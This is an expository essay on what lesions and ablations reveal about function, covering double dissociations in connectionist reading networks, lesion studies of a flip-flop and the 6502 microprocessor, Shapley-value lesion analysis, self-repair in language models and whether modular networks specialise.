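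According to Bullinaria, when the two researchers moved to larger networks, the double dissociations always gave way to single ones, in which the exceptions failed first. Bullinaria explains this with what we can call the contribution ratio. An output unit adds up what it receives from the hidden units. The contribution of hidden unit j is its activity hⱼ multiplied by the weight wⱼ of its connection to the output, so the total is S = Σ wⱼhⱼ, and the contribution ratio of unit j is:

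Cⱼ = wⱼhⱼ / S

The output is then squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. An output above 0.9 counts as a correct 1, which requires S to be above about 2.2.

The effect of a lesion depends on which unit it removes. Suppose that an output should be 1 and that three hidden units contribute +9, −7 and +4. The total is 6, so the answer is correct. The ratio of the first unit's contribution to the total is 9/6, or 1.5. Removing that unit leaves a total of −3, and the output falls to about 0.05, which is wrong. Removing the second unit instead raises the total to 13 and leaves the answer correct.

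Now suppose 100 hidden units produce the same total of 6, with 80 contributing +0.1 each and 20 contributing −0.1 each. Each contribution is only 1/60 of the total in size, so losing any one unit changes the total by just 0.1. If a random lesion leaves a fraction α of the units, the total will be close to 6α. It drops below 2.2 when α is less than about 0.37, so the answer should stay the same until about 63 units are gone, and it matters little which ones they are.

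Bullinaria compared 10,000 of these ratios in networks with 30 and with 100 hidden units, trained on the same mixture of regular and irregular items. With 100 hidden units, very few ratios were above 1. With 30, many contributions were much larger than the total they belonged to, so removing them would change the output drastically. Bullinaria concludes that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before these effects disappear.

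Plaut's network, with 10 hidden units between spelling and meaning, looks small by this standard. Bullinaria nevertheless accepts its main result as genuine in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*. The two damaged parts of the network contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, which explains why damaging them has opposite effects.

Size also makes real modules harder to find. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. A random lesion of 5 units would miss all the multiplication units about 24 percent of the time, and a lesion of 20 units would miss them about 0.3 percent of the time. Random damage large enough to matter would therefore almost always affect both abilities, so the lack of a double dissociation would be weak evidence that the network had no modules.

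### Why regular and frequent items last longest

When damaged, large networks still lose some abilities before others, and the order follows from how they learn. In a network that Bullinaria trained to read aloud, extra practice on DINT improved performance on TINT, because both words require the same changes to the weights. Practice on PINT made TINT worse, and practice on COMB hardly affected it. Training on regular words thus improves performance on other regular words, while the weight changes for an irregular word and its neighbours partly cancel out. The network also performs well on frequent words, because training adjusts the weights for them more often.

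By the end of training, regular and frequent items therefore tend to have totals further from the point of failure. For example, a regular item might have a total of 10 and an irregular one a total of 4. If damage shrinks both totals in proportion, the irregular item fails once about 45 percent of the units are gone, and the regular one fails at about 78 percent. Between those points, the network gets the regular item right and the irregular one wrong. No amount of this damage makes it get the irregular item right and the regular one wrong, which is why Bullinaria and Chater found only single dissociations.

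The same reasoning accounts for some details of surface dyslexia. In Bullinaria's reading network, the nearest wrong answer for an irregular word was usually its regular pronunciation, so damage produced the kind of mistake that people with surface dyslexia make. Damage to a single network could thus reproduce KT's loss of irregular words, but not WB's loss of non-words. The double dissociation between those two patients remains a serious problem for theories with only one route from print to sound.

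A network that Marchman trained in 1993 to form past tenses seemed to contradict this, since damage harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones. Marchman described this as an effect of regularity, but it was an effect of frequency, because the network had seen some irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular verbs. When Bullinaria made irregular items 20 times as frequent in another network, damage also harmed them less than rare regular items.

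Bullinaria then looked for the point where the two effects balance. The network had 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, with no modules for either kind of item, and learned 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones. When the irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as the regular ones, light damage mostly removed regular items and heavy damage mostly removed irregular ones. On its own, a reversal like this could be a resource artefact, produced by different amounts of damage to a single capacity. But removing hidden units and cutting connections changed the two scores at different rates. By combining the two kinds of damage at carefully chosen levels, Bullinaria got a strong double dissociation that a resource artefact could not explain.

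This weakened the earlier conclusion that Bullinaria and Chater had reached without considering cases where frequency and regularity have opposing effects. Producing the result took careful tuning, but the necessary conflict does exist in real languages, where irregular words tend to be common because speakers regularise the rare ones or stop using them. In *Commentary on Thomas*, McClelland and Lupyan similarly warn against inferring separate modules from opposite losses on two experimenter-defined categories, because the categories may differ in other ways that affect the system more.

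Retraining a damaged network can strengthen a dissociation. After Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a reading network, the effect of a word's frequency depended only slightly on whether its pronunciation was consistent with that of similar words. Retraining turned this slight difference into a strong dissociation like that in surface dyslexia. Bullinaria notes that relearning could also turn a double dissociation into a single one, so researchers need to know how much recovery came before the test.

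### Chance differences between lesions

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) proposed a simpler explanation for some double dissociations. Their network formed the plurals of nouns and the past tenses of verbs, both regular (house, houses) and irregular (mouse, mice), using 130 input units, 200 hidden units and 160 output units. They made 1,065 separate lesions in one trained network, each cutting a random 3 percent of its connections.

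Although all the lesions were equally severe, their effects on regular verbs ranged from slight to serious and formed a lopsided bell curve. Scores on irregular nouns also formed a bell curve, and the two sets of scores were only partly correlated. Some lesions therefore left the network good at regular verbs but poor at irregular nouns, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett argued that these apparent double dissociations were just the tails of a distribution.

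Juola and Plunkett thought the same might be true of patients. A neurologist in an emergency ward sees many people whose head injuries cause an unremarkable mixture of problems, but journals publish the few striking cases. With enough cases to choose from, someone could find opposite losses for almost any two groups of words. Juola and Plunkett suggest that patients would sometimes do unusually well or badly even on a meaningless group, such as "words with even parity".

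This is more convincing for some comparisons in their network than for others. The undamaged network got only 20 irregular nouns right, so losing one lowered its score by 5 percentage points. If each noun had an independent 70 percent chance of surviving a lesion, scores would typically vary by about 10 points in either direction. But scores on the more than 800 regular verbs also varied widely, so the small number of nouns can't fully explain the variation.

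A more important question is whether the network was distributed in Bullinaria's sense. If all contributions were small, cutting 3 percent of the connections should reduce most totals by roughly 3 percent, and the network should lose very few correct answers. Severe losses suggest that some connections mattered a great deal or that many answers were already close to failing. The latter is quite likely, because Juola and Plunkett chose a point in training when the network was doing relatively badly so that it would be sensitive to damage. Their results show that chance can produce strikingly opposite deficits in a network of a few hundred units, but not that it would in a much larger and better-trained one.

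Plaut had raised a similar worry about studies of single patients after comparing lesions of equal size. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that in Plaut's reading network, damage to either pathway could harm either kind of word more, depending on which connections the lesion happened to remove. The usual pattern held only on average. Finding two patients with opposite impairments would therefore not show that their injuries were in different places.

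Malharin and colleagues tested this in a network with no hidden layer. It had 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of one set of connections in every copy. When they cut connections between letters and meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. When they cut connections among the meaning units, almost every copy did worse on concrete words.

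The first result is weaker than it sounds. They counted a double dissociation whenever some copies did worse on one kind of word and others did worse on the other kind. They didn't require each copy in a pair to beat the other on a different kind, so one copy could be better at both. The difference between a copy's scores on the two kinds could also be arbitrarily small.

The second result has a different problem because the measure may favour it. Malharin and colleagues scored each word by the distance between the features the network produced and the correct ones. If damage silenced every meaning unit, a word with 18 features would be √18, or about 4.2, from its target, and a word with 5 features only about 2.2. Concrete words would score worse even though the network had completely lost the meanings of both kinds of word. This effect can't explain why damage between letters and meanings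 usually harmed abstract words more, but it could exaggerate the harm to concrete words when the connections among the meaning units are lost.

Repeated lesions help with the problem that Juola and Plunkett identified. A researcher can damage many copies of one network to see whether a striking result is typical of that kind of damage or a rare accident. Hinton and Shallice's result with food words failed a simple version of this test when it did not appear in a second network.

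### Plaut and Bullinaria on the word "module"

Plaut's position is closer to Bullinaria and Chater's than it sounds. Plaut's title describes a double dissociation "without modularity", while Bullinaria and Chater had concluded that none occurs in a properly distributed network. But Bullinaria agrees that damage to two places in Plaut's network has opposite effects, and accepts the explanation for it. Bullinaria thinks they disagree only about whether to call those two places modules.

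The clean-up units are not a module on most of the definitions in use. They connect only with the meaning units, not with one another, so they aren't a densely linked group. They aren't domain-specific in Coltheart's sense either, since they process every word in the network's vocabulary. They are somewhat specialised in function, because concrete words depend on them more than abstract words do. Plaut is therefore right that the network has no module for either kind of word, and Bullinaria is right that its two lesion sites have different functions.

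The dispute over Plaut's main result is largely about definitions, and a double dissociation clearly doesn't require a separate part for each task. But a better definition would not answer two remaining questions about networks. The first is how often equal lesions in the same place have opposite effects once a network is large and well trained. Bullinaria's arithmetic suggests that opposite effects should become rare, but Juola and Plunkett's results show that a couple of hundred hidden units may not be enough to prevent them. The second is how many real double dissociations come from hidden differences between the two sets of test items, like the balance of frequency and regularity that Bullinaria had to tune by hand.

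In *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, Plaut later observed that a "functional architecture" used to mean a set of separate components, each with an assigned function. Bullinaria suggested avoiding words like "module" and instead describing what each model does and how well it fits the patients. Under that approach, we would say that Plaut's clean-up units correct a rough pattern of meaning, and do so more effectively when the meaning has many features. This description covers both concrete and abstract words. It also predicts what would happen to an abstract word with an unusually rich meaning, where the label "concrete-word module" would lead to the wrong prediction.

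## Does removing a part reveal its function in machines whose design is known?

Plaut had to work out what the clean-up units did, because training had set their weights. A radio or a memory chip allows a stricter test of the method because people designed every part. An experimenter can damage the device, guess from the failures what each part does, and check the guesses against the circuit diagram.

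In *The Brain as an Engineering Problem* (1961), the psychologist Richard Gregory warned that removing a resistor from a radio may make it howl, but this doesn't mean the resistor's job was to suppress howls. A howl can start when some of an amplifier's output leaks back into its input and the amplifier boosts it again and again. The resistor may only have set a voltage, and the howl comes from the rest of the radio working without it.

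### A memory cell with seven gates

Chater and Ganis tried the method on a flip-flop, a computer memory circuit that stores one bit. Its input was a stream of a's and b's, and it had two tasks. In repetition, a control signal stayed on and the output copied each letter as it arrived. In rehearsal, the signal went off after one letter, and the output had to keep repeating that letter whatever arrived next.

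They cut each wire in turn and damaged each of the seven logic gates, most of them in several ways. Five lesions stopped repetition but spared rehearsal, nine did the reverse, and sixteen stopped both. By the reasoning that led to the two-route model of reading, the circuit should contain a repetition module, a rehearsal module and a switch between them.

Both tasks in fact use both halves of the circuit. One half lets a letter in when the control signal is on, and the other holds whatever came in. Chater and Ganis point out that the double dissociation is even evidence against this correct description, since damage to either half should harm both tasks.

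Two different faults in a single gate can produce the puzzle. The gate is in the input half and resets the memory to "a". It should switch on only when the control signal is on and the incoming letter is an a. If it gets stuck off, the output can change from a to b but never back, so repetition fails. Rehearsal still works, because a cell that starts at "a" only has to take in one letter and keep it. If the gate instead ignores the control signal and switches on for every a, repetition works, because the signal is on throughout that task anyway, but rehearsal fails when the next a in the stream erases a stored b.

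Each fault makes the gate give the wrong output for only one of its four input combinations. The two faults are equally severe and in the same place, yet they have opposite effects. In Shallice's resource analysis, each part has a single quantity of remaining capacity, but no such quantity can describe this gate.

In a companion paper, Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, designed a network with no modules that could draw either spirals or loops. It computed each new value from the previous two:

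x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1))

Plotting each value against the one before gives a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. The network drew spirals with λ at 1.95 and loops with λ at 2.05. Ganis and Chater spread the calculation over groups of units so that no single unit mattered much. Losing more excitatory than inhibitory connections could multiply λ by 0.95, which would turn every loop into a spiral. Losing more inhibitory connections could multiply it by 1.05, which would turn every spiral into a loop. These opposite effects are a double dissociation in a distributed network, but they depend on setting both tasks very close to the threshold. If the loops were drawn with λ at 2.5, damage would have to reduce λ by more than a fifth to turn them into spirals.

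### Three games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, worked on a much larger scale. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Atari's early games console used an almost identical chip. A team called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulator based on this map could run real games, and Jonas and Kording chose *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's three "behaviors".

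They then lesioned the transistors one at a time. They forced each transistor's input high, which kept it permanently on, rather than physically removing it. They counted a game as disabled if the system never drew its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 |
| One game lost | 186 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

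(These figures add up to one more than the number of transistors on the chip.)

The 186 transistors are easy to misread as specific to particular games, because one that only *Donkey Kong* needs and another that only *Space Invaders* needs would form a perfect double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". The games are different lists of instructions, which the processor fetches from memory, decodes and carries out one after another. The transistors belong to adders, registers and other circuits that any program can use.

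A transistor could matter to only one of the three games if, for example, only that game used a certain instruction before its first frame. A fourth game might use the same instruction, and then the label "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would no longer be accurate. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may also have been needed later in a game. The test ended at the first frame, so it would have missed a transistor that a game needed only when the player scored a point. The lesions therefore showed which transistors were needed to start three particular games, but very little about what any transistor did or whether it did anything else.

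Other standard methods from neuroscience also produced plausible findings that explained little. The switching of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A probe might well have read brightness from them. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers affected the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip computes.

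*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the outcome "sobering" and uses it to question whether anyone can infer the processes behind behavior by examining the processor. But the experiment was a hard case for lesions in particular, because starting a game involves many operations at once and a transistor is far smaller than the circuits that carry them out. Jonas and Kording say lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation.

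*The Tale of the Neuroscientists and the Computer* (Brown, 2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few with a specific fault in their video output, and finds that the damage overlaps on the video card. Brown doubts that this amounts to understanding the computer. Still, the neuropsychologist correctly identifies what the card does, because the card is a large part with one main job and the test happened to measure that job.

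Jonas and Kording accept that lesioning the console's entire graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they deny that this would count as understanding. They want the hierarchy of operations that an electrical engineer would know. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that describing a chip's modules one by one, then combining them using the wiring diagram, might satisfy such an engineer. Someone checking a module's label may need only a rough answer about whether the part does the job the label names.

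### When removing a part changes nothing

Redundancy leads to the opposite mistake, in which an experimenter concludes that a part doesn't do a job because removing it has no effect. If two lamps light a room and either is bright enough to read by, switching them off one at a time will show that neither is necessary for reading, even though both light the room. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* describes this pattern in brains, where it may take a particular combination of lesions to produce a deficit.

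The remedy is to remove parts together as well as separately. This gives a score for every combination, and researchers then need a way to divide the credit. Many use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Start with every part removed and restore the parts one at a time in a random order. Credit each part with the change in the score when it returns, and average that credit over all possible orders:

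φᵢ = average of [v(S + i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of parts restored before part i, and v is the system's score. If lamp A is restored first, it gets all 100 points and lamp B gets none. If B is restored first, it gets all 100 instead, so each lamp averages 50 across the two orders.

The Shapley value alone can't distinguish two spare parts from two indispensable ones. Compare the lamps with the battery and bulb of a torch:

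| | Two lamps | Battery and bulb |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts present | 100 | 100 |
| Either part removed | 100 | 0 |
| Both parts removed | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each part | 50 | 50 |
| Interaction | −100 | +100 |

The interaction in the last row is the pair's joint contribution minus what each part contributes when the other is missing. This is 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 for the lamps and 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 for the torch. A negative number means the parts overlap, and a positive one means they contribute more together than separately.

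Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used these measures to respond directly to Jonas and Kording. Their study also involved *Space Invaders*, but they examined a tiny neural network that played the game, with wiring produced by an evolutionary algorithm. The network had 19 neurons, including one for each of the six actions it could choose. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player, so it was a weak player but had learned something.

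Removing single neurons suggested that two of the inputs mattered most and that neuron 0, which stood for "no action", hardly mattered. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut single connections instead, the most damaging cut was to a connection from neuron 0 to itself. That cut crippled the network, even though removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

An input called −4 excited neuron 0, and neuron 0's connection to itself suppressed that excitation. Without this suppression, "no action" beat the other actions and the player stayed still while the aliens fired. Cutting the connection from −4 as well removed the excitation, so the suppression was no longer needed and the score recovered. Neuroscientists call such a recovery the Sprague effect, after cases in which a second brain lesion partly or completely reverses the harm done by an earlier one. Removing neuron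 0 was harmless because it removed both the excitation and the suppression.

Single lesions did not reveal this relationship, because cutting the connection from −4 alone made almost no difference. The Shapley analysis gave that connection a large negative value and ranked neuron 0 as the most influential neuron. The interaction analysis identified the two connections as the most strongly linked pair. *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (Young, Hilgetag and Scannell, 2000) had reported a similar failure in a simulated network of brain connections, where every conventional lesion inference, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

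Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the single-lesion ranking as biased, but the two rankings partly measure different things. Removing neuron 0 alone already shows that the intact network doesn't need it. The Shapley value measures how much the neuron matters across many damaged networks, which on average lack half of their other parts. That is useful for finding hidden back-ups and parts that work against each other, but a high value doesn't mean that the intact network needs the part. It also doesn't identify what the part computes, as Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge. They learned about the brake by examining the connections and watching the activity during a game.

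The other difficulty is the number of combinations to test. Nineteen neurons have 524,288 possible combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons instead of testing every combination. On Jonas and Kording's chip, testing every pair of transistors would take about 6.2 million lesions, and testing every group of three would take many more.

### Language models that compensate

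Parts of a language model can compensate when another part is removed, unlike the second lamp, which doesn't get brighter when the first goes out. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, which moves information between the words of a text, while a model was recalling facts. A later attention layer then contributed more and made up some of the loss.

No weights changed. The later layer behaved differently because its input was different, which is what Farah had warned about in patients. McGrath and colleagues were surprised because the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so trains a network to work without them.

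Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They found that the rest of the model compensated for the missing head, in models of several families and sizes and on ordinary text as well as specially chosen examples. The compensation was usually incomplete, sometimes excessive, and varied greatly between prompts. Some of it came from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed.

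Some of the recovery after a head is removed needs no response from any later head or neuron. Before a model of this kind chooses its next word, it rescales the sum of its parts' contributions to a standard size. In a simplified example, the parts contribute 6 units in the direction of the right answer and 8 in an unrelated direction. The combined length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so after rescaling, the answer gets 6/10, or 0.6. If a head that supplied 2 of the 6 units is removed and the scale stays the same, the answer falls to 0.4. But the combined length also shrinks, to about 8.9, so the answer gets 4/8.9, or about 0.45. Rescaling alone restores almost a quarter of what the head contributed.

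Ranking heads by how much their removal harms the model will therefore place some of them too low. Researchers can avoid this by holding all later parts, and the final scale, at their values from before the ablation. This measures the head's direct contribution in the intact model, which can differ greatly from what the model loses in an ordinary ablation. A claim that a head is necessary depends on the ordinary ablation.

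### What replaces the missing activity

Jonas and Kording forced transistors on. Forcing them off might well have picked out different transistors from the 186 they found. Researchers who ablate part of a neural network must make the same kind of choice, because later parts will still receive some number from it. They can set the part's activity to zero, set it to its average, or resample it by using its activity on another input chosen at random.

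Suppose that a part of a language model has an activity of 12 on legal texts and 8 on medical ones, and that the two kinds of text are equally common. Later layers use legal vocabulary if the number is above 10 and medical vocabulary otherwise. They have never received a number below 5 and produce gibberish when they do. These invented scores give the percentage of texts with the right vocabulary:

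| Replacement | Legal texts | Medical texts | Apparent role of the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undamaged) | 100 | 100 | |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Needed for writing anything |
| Average (10) | 0 | 100 | Legal specialist |
| Resampled (12 or 8) | 50 | 50 | Affects both subjects equally |

The part signals which subject a text is about. Setting it to zero produces gibberish, which makes the part look essential to all writing. But like Gregory's howl, the gibberish comes from the remaining parts, because later layers receive a number outside their usual range. Setting the part to its average, 10, avoids the gibberish but makes the part look specialized for legal text, only because 10 happens to fall on the medical side of the dividing line. An average can also be a value that the part never produces, as it is here.

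Resampling gives the best description of the three, because the later layers receive only values they normally receive. But it understates how much the model depends on the part, since half of the random replacements come from the right subject. Taking every replacement from a text on the other subject, which is a form of activation patching, would reduce both scores to zero.

Even a realistic number can mislead if another part of the model also signals the subject. The later layers would then receive "legal" from one part and "medical" from the other, a contradiction that may never arise in normal use. If the model failed, the experimenter would need to find out whether it had lost information it needed or had received conflicting signals.

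## Does dividing a network into modules make the modules specialise?

Plaut's reading network and Chater and Ganis's memory circuit produced double dissociations although neither had a module for each task. When an engineer does divide a network into modules and trains it as a whole, the question is whether each module ends up with its own job. Béna and Goodman studied this in a setting where specialisation should be easy.

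### Two modules and one bit

The network has two recurrent modules, meaning that the neurons in each module pass activity back and forth over several time steps. In the main experiment, each module has 25 neurons, receives a picture of one handwritten digit and has its own output. Connections inside a module are dense, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between modules exist, and the experimenters set p.

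The network has to name the first digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the second otherwise, so for 0 and 3 the answer is 3. To keep the task balanced, Béna and Goodman also trained the network to give the digit this rule doesn't select. In the tidy solution, each module recognises its own digit and needs to send the other only one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

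Q, the standard score for structural modularity, starts with the share of connections that lie inside modules. It then subtracts the share that would lie there if someone rewired the network at random while keeping each neuron's number of connections. Two modules of n neurons have 2n² connections inside them and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Random rewiring would put half of the connections inside. Therefore:

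Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

With 25 neurons in each module, there are 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections in each direction:

| Connections each way | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 208 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

The modularity score Q can't exceed 0.5 for a network split into two equal modules, so a network with a Q of 0.4 looks very modular. Nine-tenths of its connections are within modules, but it still has about 69 connections in each direction between the modules to carry a one-bit message.

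### Three measures of specialisation

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. The first was the probe described earlier, which identifies a digit from one module's activity. For the ablation measure, they trained a single classifier to identify the digits from both modules, then blanked out one module to see which digit the classifier could no longer identify. The correlation measure compares a module's activity on pairs of inputs that share a digit. A module responds mainly to the first digit if its activity is similar for inputs that share that digit, but not for inputs that share only the second.

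All three measures use the same scale. Suppose a probe of module A correctly identifies the first digit 95 percent of the time and the second digit 50 percent. Guessing would give 10 percent, so the scores above chance are (95 − 10)/90 = 0.94 and (50 − 10)/90 = 0.44. The difference, 0.5, is the module's specialisation. The network as a whole also scores 0.5 if module B has the same figures with the digits reversed, but it scores zero if both modules specialise equally in the first digit.

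Even the ablation measure uses a new classifier rather than the network's own answers to the parity task. All three measures therefore test what information a module's activity contains. A module that received the other digit but did not use it would count as less specialised, even though it performed only its own part of the task.

### Weak specialisation in strongly modular networks

Networks with a Q above 0.4 showed only weak specialisation until Q came close to its maximum, when specialisation rose sharply. All three measures showed this pattern.

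The change looks sharp partly because of the scale. Cutting the connections between the modules from 69 to one greatly reduces the possible traffic between them but changes Q by only a tenth. Béna and Goodman found the relationship clearer when they plotted specialisation against p on a logarithmic scale, and they acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structure. It would be a mistake to treat 0.4, or any other value of Q, as a threshold for specialisation.

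The most specialised networks were also bad at the task. According to the supplement to Béna and Goodman, accuracy with the sparsest wiring was only about 60 percent. A network that recognised both digits perfectly but picked one at random would be right 55 percent of the time, because the digits match in one pair out of ten. So these modules were specialised largely because so little information passed between them that even the one bit they needed was mostly lost. Networks with more connections were more accurate, but their modules mixed information about the two digits instead of sending only the parity.

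Béna and Goodman went on to vary the design, the size of the modules and the inputs.

The modules specialised much more when each received only its own digit than when both received both digits. When both received both digits, specialisation depended mainly on the number of neurons, and it appeared when the modules became too small for either to recognise both digits by itself. When each received only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules mattered most.

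The modules specialised less when their inputs were correlated. If the two digits are often the same, recognising one reveals a lot about the other, so there is less work to divide between the modules. The modules specialised more when they received letters from separate sets, so that learning to read one set helped less with the other.

Adding a bottleneck of five neurons before the final output increased specialisation, possibly because it left the output layer less able to do the computation itself. Sharing one output between the modules also increased it. With separate outputs, the module with the stronger response determines the answer, and in many networks one module came to determine most answers, which required information about both digits. Networks with two completely separate pathways had less specialised modules than networks whose pathways joined at the end, although the separate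 pathways look more modular in a diagram.

Béna and Goodman point out that modules are arguably also specialising when one decides and the other supplies context. Their measures miss this because they only test for a division by digit. Someone who had labelled the modules "decider" and "adviser" might have concluded that the same networks had specialised.

### Specialisation that changes within a run

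A module's specialisation could also change while the network was processing a single pair of digits. Béna and Goodman measured it at every time step in networks with separate inputs and a shared output. Before the modules communicated, each module's activity reflected its own digit. When there were many connections between them, specialisation fell sharply as soon as communication began and then stayed level. Because the images didn't change, one exchange could pass on nearly all the useful information.

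When the experimenters added fresh noise to the pictures at each step, specialisation kept falling. Each step now provided new evidence about both digits, so communication between the modules remained useful.

In another version, each module received pure noise until its digit appeared at a random moment. If only the first digit had appeared, both modules came to specialise in it. Once the second digit appeared, each module began to specialise in its own digit before the two mixed again. A label such as "first-digit module" would be right at some steps and wrong at others, even though the weights stayed the same. Testing a module only at the end of a run could miss a division of labour that existed at the start.

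### Earlier experiments

Earlier work had already given reasons to doubt that modules specialise by default. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 models on artificial problems made up of known rules. In the simplest problems, a model received two numbers and a marker showing which rule to apply, and each rule was a different weighted sum of the numbers. The modular models had as many modules as rules, and they learned how much each module should contribute to each answer.

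In some models, Mittal and colleagues assigned one module to each rule by hand. These models did best in most comparisons, especially with many rules. Models that had to learn the assignment didn't find it, and often failed to even when the rule marker alone determined which modules contributed. Some modules went almost unused while others covered several rules, and this imbalance got worse as the number of rules rose from 2 to 32. The learned modular models generally beat undivided ones, but often by a small margin.

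Nothing in training favoured the intended division of labour in the translation example. In these experiments, the clean division gave better results and the models were capable of it, but training still didn't produce it. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) reports a similar result in networks with two predefined groups of neurons. The task required remembering two independent things, but the groups didn't divide them up unless training penalised the groups for sharing information. A later section discusses this approach.

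The connections between modules can matter as much as the modules themselves. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) used pictures of scattered letters and digits, with questions such as whether an A was to the left of a B. Each network had three modules of identical design. The first received the word for one object, the second received the word for the other object, and the third received the relation. In a tree layout, the two object modules each received the picture and passed their results to the relation module. In a chain layout, the first module received the picture and passed its output to the second, which passed its own output to the third.

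In the hardest version, training paired each first object with only one second object, and the test used all the other pairs. The tree was almost perfect on the new pairs, while the chain did barely better than guessing. But the chain had little difficulty when training covered every pair. Testing both networks only on familiar questions would have given no reason to think that only the tree had learned to combine its modules.

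Bahdanau and colleagues also trained networks to learn which of the layouts to use, and the results depended heavily on the initial probability of each layout. On the hardest version, networks that started with a 90 percent probability of using the tree got fewer than 1 percent of new questions wrong. Those that started at 10 percent got 32 or 48 percent wrong, depending on the type of module.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional modules in networks that had not been divided into modules. They froze a trained network and learned a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to remove, so that the network could still do one chosen task with as few weights as possible. The remaining weights are sufficient for that task.

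One network had to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. Since both are the same operation on the same range of numbers, a single adder could have served for both. The network learned two instead. In a feedforward network, where activity passes through the layers only once, removing the weights used for the first sum had these effects:

| Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
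|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those used for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Those used for c + d | 92% | 21% |

This is a clear double dissociation between two copies of one function. It would be evidence that the network has separate parts for the two sums, but not that the parts compute different things. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs. These networks did use partly separate weights for the two operations, mostly in the middle layers. But overall, whether two tasks shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the tasks were. This fits the large effect of separate inputs in Béna and Goodman's networks.

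Scarce capacity leaves less room for duplication, which leads to specialisation when the jobs differ and to sharing when they are the same. Béna and Goodman found more specialisation when neurons were scarce, since two large modules can both learn to recognise both digits. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. The tasks began to share many weights only when free ones ran out, because a large network can learn the same skill again for each new task.

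### Following the routes through a network

In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Goodman again studied the link between structure and function, this time with Jatin Sharma and Danyal Akarca. In one task, a recurrent network received 16 inputs in four groups and had to recover the average of each group. The best solution keeps the groups separate, but the connections among the network's hidden neurons had a correlation of only 0.24 with that ideal pattern.

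The researchers then added up the routes from each input to each output, including routes through several hidden neurons. If W is the table of connection strengths, W² gives the combined strength of all two-step routes, W³ of all three-step routes, and so on. They gave longer routes less weight and ignored any too long to finish within a run. The resulting pattern had a correlation of 0.99 with the ideal one. On three other tasks, the correlations were between 0.92 and 0.99 for the routes and below 0.2 for the direct connections.

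This comparison put the direct connections at a disadvantage because hidden neurons have no fixed order. Even four perfectly separate groups would give a low correlation if their neurons were listed in a jumbled order. Still, the routes, which were derived entirely from the network's weights, recovered what it did with its inputs. So the full set of weights can be very informative about function even when a summary such as Q isn't. Q counts how many connections cross a boundary but ignores their strengths, signs and where they lead.

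### Small networks and large ones

A network of 50 neurons may have little in common with a modern AI system, as Béna and Goodman acknowledge. Their set-up could be too simple for specialisation to emerge, and they tested only two modules and one kind of training. Specialised structures might also span both modules, in which case their measures wouldn't detect them. Saha and colleagues have since found separable functions in subspaces of networks whose individual neurons seemed unspecialised.

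The objection does little to weaken the main conclusion that structural modularity doesn't guarantee specialisation. One counter-example is enough to refute a guarantee, and a task with an almost ready-made division of labour makes a good one. The problem also occurs in larger models. In Cao and colleagues' language models, under the four existing training recipes, the router picked the designated legal or biomedical expert about as often as expected by chance, or less often.

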